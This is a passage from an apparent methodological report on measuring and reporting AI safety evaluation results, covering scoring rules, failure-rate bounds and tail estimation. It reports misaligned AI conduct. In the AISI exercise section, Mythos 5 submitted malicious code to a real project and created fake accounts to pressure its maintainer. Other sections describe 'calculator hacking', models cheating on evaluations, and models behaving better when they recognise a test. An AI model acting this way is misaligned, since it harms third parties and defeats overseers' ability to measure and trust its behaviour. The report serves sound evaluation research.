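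These results can't be compared with an evaluator's forecasts, because the agent rates a run that has already ended. It has seen the error messages and its own last steps, so a perfect judge in its position could reach a score of 0. An evaluator who forecasts a run before it starts can't expect a score below p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success on that task. Users would also rely on the agent's confidence to decide whether to check finished work, and on the evaluator's forecast to decide whether to give the agent the task at all. Asking the agent for its confidence before it starts would make the scores comparable.

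### Failures that happen once in a thousand runs

The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters more for rare failures. Suppose an agent deletes a database in one of 1,000 runs. The table shows the average scores of four forecasters, each of whom used a single probability for all the runs.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000 | infinite |
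| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001000 | 0.0115 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001080 | 0.0146 |

The Brier score is nearly the same for the forecaster who called the accident impossible and the one who stated the right rate. If an evaluator averaged these scores with scores for ordinary tasks, the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. The log score separates the two forecasters clearly, because its penalty when an event happens grows without limit as the probability stated for that event approaches zero.

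An infinite penalty is awkward because a single one decides the whole comparison. Turtel and colleagues avoided it in training by raising every forecast below 0.001 to 0.001, which capped the penalty at 6.9. With that floor, a forecast of one in a million scores the same as one in a thousand, so an evaluator concerned with rarer failures needs a lower floor. It is simpler not to forecast 0 at all. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent.

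No score can make up for too few runs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 runs will contain no failure. In that case, a forecaster who gave a failure probability of 0 will have the best score under either rule.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

After a serious incident, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains why this is a poor way to judge forecasters. If they are graded only when a catastrophe has happened, always predicting one becomes a good strategy.

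Scoring only the unsafe runs can reward evaluators who overstate risk. Suppose ten of 1,000 agent runs are unsafe, and one evaluator stated a 1 percent risk for every run while another stated 90 percent. On the ten unsafe runs, the first has a Brier score of 0.98 and the second 0.01, where lower is better. Over all 1,000 runs, the first scores 0.0099 and the second 0.80. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that selecting cases by outcome also makes well-calibrated forecasts look too mild. An evaluator can safely select runs by something known beforehand, such as whether the agent had permission to delete files.

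Threshold-weighted scores focus on extreme outcomes without dropping the runs in which nothing extreme happened. For the CRPS, the evaluator sets a threshold in advance, replaces every forecast or observed value below it with the threshold itself, and then applies the ordinary formula.

Suppose a run that costs more than $50 is a problem, and two evaluators each use a set of four earlier runs as their forecast. The first evaluator's runs cost $10, $20, $30 and $90, and the second's cost $10, $20, $30 and $40.

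| Cost of the next run | Score of the forecast that includes $90 | Score of the forecast that stays below $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 2.5 | 0 |
| $130 | 62.5 | 80 |

The forecast that includes an expensive run receives a small penalty when the next run is cheap and scores better when the next run is expensive. Both cases count toward the expected score, so exaggerating the risk doesn't improve it. The threshold-weighted score ignores differences below $50, so the evaluator still needs the ordinary CRPS to judge the rest of the forecast.

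*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare four learned weather models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of record-breaking weather over land in 2022. The threshold at each location was the record for that calendar month between 1979 and 2021. For heat two days ahead, the learned models' threshold-weighted scores were 18 to 34 percent better than ECMWF's. When the threshold was raised above the old record by two standard deviations of the local monthly extremes, their scores were 55 to 62 percent better.

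Grading only the records that occurred would have changed the conclusion. At the higher threshold, the learned model WeatherNext 2 was 61 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble on the threshold-weighted score, but 18 percent worse on the cases where the temperature passed the threshold. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they happened, which improved its score on those cases and worsened it on all others. WeatherNext 2 forecast them about two thirds as often as they happened.

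A safety evaluator would want to know both results, because fewer false alarms are an improvement but don't show that a forecaster is better at anticipating the disasters that occur. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the original heat records came from cases in which no record was broken. The evidence at the higher threshold is also limited, with only 28 cases of extreme heat, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

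The results also depended on which data the researchers treated as truth. They first checked the forecasts against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that most of the learned models had trained on. When they switched to ECMWF's own analyses, three of the four learned models generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the original heat records, although most regained an advantage at higher thresholds. An evaluator who scores forecasts of unsafe behaviour can run a similar check by having a second grader judge the same runs.

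## How safety evaluation results should be reported

Most safety results are failure rates, which give the probability that a run shows a specified unwanted behaviour under stated conditions. Even rare failures matter, because a single one may do serious harm and users will repeat the task far more often than any evaluator can. A developer counting how many bugs an agent fixes can ignore one bad run in a thousand, but a safety evaluator can't if the agent deleted a customer's database in that run.

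*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. Two agents with failure rates of 0.01 and 0.1 percent will probably both complete 100 test runs without a failure. Over a million runs, the first would fail about 100 times and the second about 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same and that requests are independent. The expected number is still correct without independence, but failures with a common trigger will come in bursts. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation under strict, medium and broad definitions.

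### What evaluators report now

Reporting practice varies even within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives 95 percent confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). For attackers that adapt over several turns, it instead plots how often the model resists all n attempts, which is pass^k applied to safety. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent those in ordinary traffic. Six days after publication, it added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

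Published numbers can also change. OpenAI later corrected some of the card's health scores because of a misconfigured test. It also notes that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. Anyone comparing two cards therefore needs the dates and exact model versions.

Some evaluation choices affect a result more than the reported interval would suggest. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, lists the access OpenAI gave it for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, including access to the model's raw reasoning, and states that its measurement depends heavily on how it detects and treats the model's attempts to cheat. Two evaluators with identical transcripts could publish different scores if one counted a cheating run as a failure and the other discarded it.

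A count of failures includes only those that someone found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and a fourth case was found among them in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no other case as severe.

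### Refusals that flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often repeating a request changes the safety verdict. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling configurations (four temperatures with five seeds each). A language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label.

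| Temperature | Prompts whose label changed between seeds, across the four models | Agreement of one answer with the majority of five, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 12% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 10 to 18% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 11 to 20% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 13 to 24% | 90.3% |

Different judge models produced the two columns. With all 20 configurations pooled, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 92.5 percent of the time.

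Some of the flips come from the middle label, partial compliance. On average, 24.9 percent of prompts flipped with three labels, 17.8 percent when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4 percent when it counted as refusal. The judge also caused some flips by itself. At temperature 0, it accounted for at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 7B, because the model's five answers to each of those prompts were identical.

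Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, enough for about 95 percent agreement with the majority result. But for many safety questions, the majority result is the wrong measure. It counts a prompt that gets harmful help in three of 20 attempts as a refusal, although anyone willing to try a few times could get that help. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once. For half of those, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average.

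Sampling one answer per prompt can mislabel many individual prompts and still give a sound estimate of the overall rate. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9 percent of its answers, and one answer to each of the 876 prompts would estimate that figure with a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The models tested were small and gave single answers of at most 512 tokens, so the percentages don't carry over to large models working as agents.

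### Turning one incident into a rate

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides better evidence about agents. AISI gave several models a security exercise in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, but the agents also had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

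Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs came from one model, Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the exercise 43 times. Its rate was therefore 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 35 percent, and the pooled rate of 8 percent does not accurately describe any of the models.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. To find out how readily models would do this again, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack:

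1. They compacted the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the code.
2. They corrected wording in the summary that described real people as simulated, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They had each model continue from the summary for up to 50 turns. Another language model, with no internet access, made up the tools' responses.
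4. They classified whether the agent continued the attack, which included preparing for it.

Each model had 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 in total. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. If those 25 runs were independent, its true rate of continuing the attack at that level was at least 89 percent. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12 percent, with an interval of about 4 to 30 percent.

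These are rates of continuing from one point in one run, so they don't show how often a fresh run would reach that point. For a wider view, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
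| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's context window before reaching the turn limit.

### What clean runs rule out

Evaluators often find no failures at all. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, report no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. How much such a result rules out depends on the number of runs. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

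(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a test can easily miss a failure that users will meet. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a failure mode is absent from m test runs and appears at least once in N runs after release:

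(1 − p)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, with 300 test runs and a million runs in use, the chance is 97 percent.

The bound is weaker if the runs cover only a few scenarios. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs and GPT-5.5 had none in 500, so the formula gives bounds of 1 and 0.6 percent. But both models were tested on the same 100 scenarios. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, repeat runs add no information, and the bound is 3 percent for both models.

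Most cases lie between these extremes. A common approximation replaces n with an effective number of runs:

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of runs per scenario and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between scenarios. Suppose 300 clean runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1 to 5.5 percent. If r is 1, it rises to 10 percent. The evaluator can't estimate r from clean runs, because they all end the same way, and has to estimate it from a more common behaviour or count each scenario only once.

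The worst behaviour a report describes also depends on the number of runs. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 200. An evaluator who does ten runs has a 5 percent chance of seeing it, while one who does 1,000 runs has a 99 percent chance. The more thorough evaluator will probably publish the more alarming transcript, even though both tested the same agent. Readers can compare the worst behaviour in two reports only if both give the number of runs and the numbers are similar.

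### Estimating failures that testing missed

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, so several groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if its first few answers are harmless. They call this chance the elicitation probability and estimate it by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful text. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will include worse ones.

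They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt expected among n, then −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if p is 0.01 percent for 100 prompts and 0.1 percent for 1,000, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Another fall of a quarter gives 5.2 for 10,000 prompts, or a p of 0.6 percent, and the next gives 3.9 for 100,000 prompts, or 2.1 percent. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten highest values in the evaluation.

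Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler curve. A tenfold error is small enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but too large to rank two similar models.

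The forecasts assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. The experiments used short answers and multiple-choice questions. The method could take a lot of compute for agents, since estimating the elicitation probability of 1,000 scenarios with 100 runs each takes 100,000 runs. It can also fail if the dangerous behaviour has a separate cause that never appeared in the test, because the fitted trend then describes only the milder failures.

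*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead makes harmful answers more common and then corrects for having done so, a technique known as importance sampling. It adjusts the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each one by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

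If 20 of 100 answers sampled from a modified model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate for the original is 0.02 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 answers to find one harmful case. The evaluator needs access to the model's internals, which few outsiders have. Long agent runs would probably be difficult too, because each run's weight is a product of probability ratios over thousands of tokens, so a handful of runs could dominate the estimate.

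### Forecasts that OpenAI checked

For more common misbehaviour, a developer can forecast a rate and then check it against what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. A language model graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of answers showing each kind as the forecast of its rate after release.

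The team at OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. It revised them after release using an improved method, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The team also made retrospective forecasts for two earlier models. Most of the 60 forecasts across the three models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service, which more samples from the same environment would not have corrected.

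Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts had no better a log score than a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a forecast is most useful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts made by simulated deployment, both for ChatGPT and for use inside the company.

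The team's treatment of unknown misbehaviour is a good model for reporting a clean result. With about 700,000 real answers to search, the team calculated that it should detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least once in 35,000 answers. It also stated that this figure assumes there are at most ten new kinds and that the search finds any kind that appears at least ten times.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. In a test with about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI staff, a language model imitated the tools' responses. With access to the original code and past tool responses, among other aids, it produced runs that a second model could hardly distinguish from real ones. A simulation of one million conversations will still probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

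### The case for the weather forecasters' methods

| Method | Use in safety reporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Measure the failure rate and its spread over repeated runs | Misses errors common to every run |
| Predictability horizon | Continue a run from a saved point to see how often an incident recurs | The weather formula has little support in language models |
| Consistency test | Check a new server or scaffold before comparing failure rates | Needs very many runs to detect a change in a rare failure |
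| Proper scoring rule | Grade forecasts of failure rates after release | Needs outcomes to compare them with |

Ensembles are the easiest to justify, because a failure rate is only meaningful across multiple runs. AISI's replay shows why continuing from a saved point is useful, since it turned one alarming transcript into a measured rate under nine versions of the evidence. Consistency tests matter most when a developer claims that a new model is safer than the last, because a changed scaffold or memory limit could produce the same drop in the failure rate. Scoring rules give developers a reason to state the rate they expect. For very rare events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes proper scores that stay finite when a forecast is zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

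Repeated runs cost money, and the number needed depends on the decision. Twenty-five replays were enough to show that Mythos 5 nearly always continued its attack. Ruling out a failure rate above 10 percent takes about 30 clean runs, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. An evaluator who can afford only 20 runs, all of them clean, can still publish the count and the 14 percent bound. Reporting the settings and the number of runs adds almost nothing to the cost.

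An ensemble of runs measures a model's average behavior, so it can miss the worst case that an attacker would look for. But searching for the worst case doesn't replace measuring the average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail. A safety report therefore needs both the failure rate in ordinary use and the share of scenarios in which the model withstood an attacker, with a description of the attacker and the number of attempts allowed.

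More runs cannot correct for a model that behaves better because it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails in 5 percent of the runs it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, its measured failure rate will be 0.5 percent. This effect may already be present in published results. In only 2 percent of its runs in AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

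The measured attack rate can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if the targets seemed real.

Models are less likely to recognise a test when it is more realistic. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests but only about 5 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations. Evaluators can also report how often the model mentioned being tested and give a separate failure rate for the runs in which it didn't. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

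Safety forecasters seldom find out whether they were right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports no consensus on the state of the art in estimating AI risk and lists validation among the unsolved problems. OpenAI's forecasts show that a developer can check rates of common misbehaviour within weeks of a release. For rare disasters, evaluators could forecast the steps that lead up to them. AISI's exercises, for example, recorded when an agent investigated an outside target or created a fake identity, as well as when it delivered malicious code. Forecasts of early steps can be checked sooner because those steps happen more often, but their accuracy doesn't guarantee that a forecast of the last step will be accurate.

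### A specimen entry

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and settings | Agent A, version of 2 November 2026, standard scaffold, temperature 1.0, at most 200 tool calls, production safeguards off |
| Failure | The agent uses a password or key that the task did not authorise (definition fixed before the first run) |
| Runs | 300 scenarios drawn at random from past office tasks, two runs each with new seeds. Another 12 runs crashed before the agent acted and were replaced |
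| Result | 9 failures in 600 runs, spread over 7 scenarios: 1.5 percent, 95 percent interval 0.7 to 3.2 percent |
| Grading | A language model flagged 14 runs. Two people confirmed 9 of them, then read 300 of the other 586 and found no missed failures |
| Clean result | No run deleted user data. Upper bound 1 percent, counting each scenario once |
| Under attack | An automated attacker with 20 attempts per scenario caused the failure in 12 of 50 scenarios |
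| Test recognition | The agent mentioned a possible test in 24 runs, none of them failures. Failure rate in the other 576 runs: 1.6 percent |
| Variation covered | Seeds, scenarios, two types of GPU, three weeks of changing server load |
| Variation not covered | Other scaffolds, other wordings of each task |
| Forecast | In a random sample of 5,000 office runs from the first month after release, the same grading will find 75 failures (80 percent interval 35 to 150). The previous version's rate would give 120 |

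The interval accounts for the repeated scenarios. Two scenarios failed both times and five failed once, so the 600 runs give about as much information as 416 independent ones. Counting all 12 crashed runs as failures would raise the rate to 3.4 percent. Even after the grading check, up to four missed failures could plausibly remain among the 286 runs that nobody read, and four would raise the rate to 2.2 percent.

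The forecast's interval is wider than the test results alone would justify, because real tasks may differ from the sampled ones. The previous version's rate is the baseline for the forecast. On the log score, the forecast of 75 does better than this baseline if the sample contains 95 failures or fewer, and worse otherwise.
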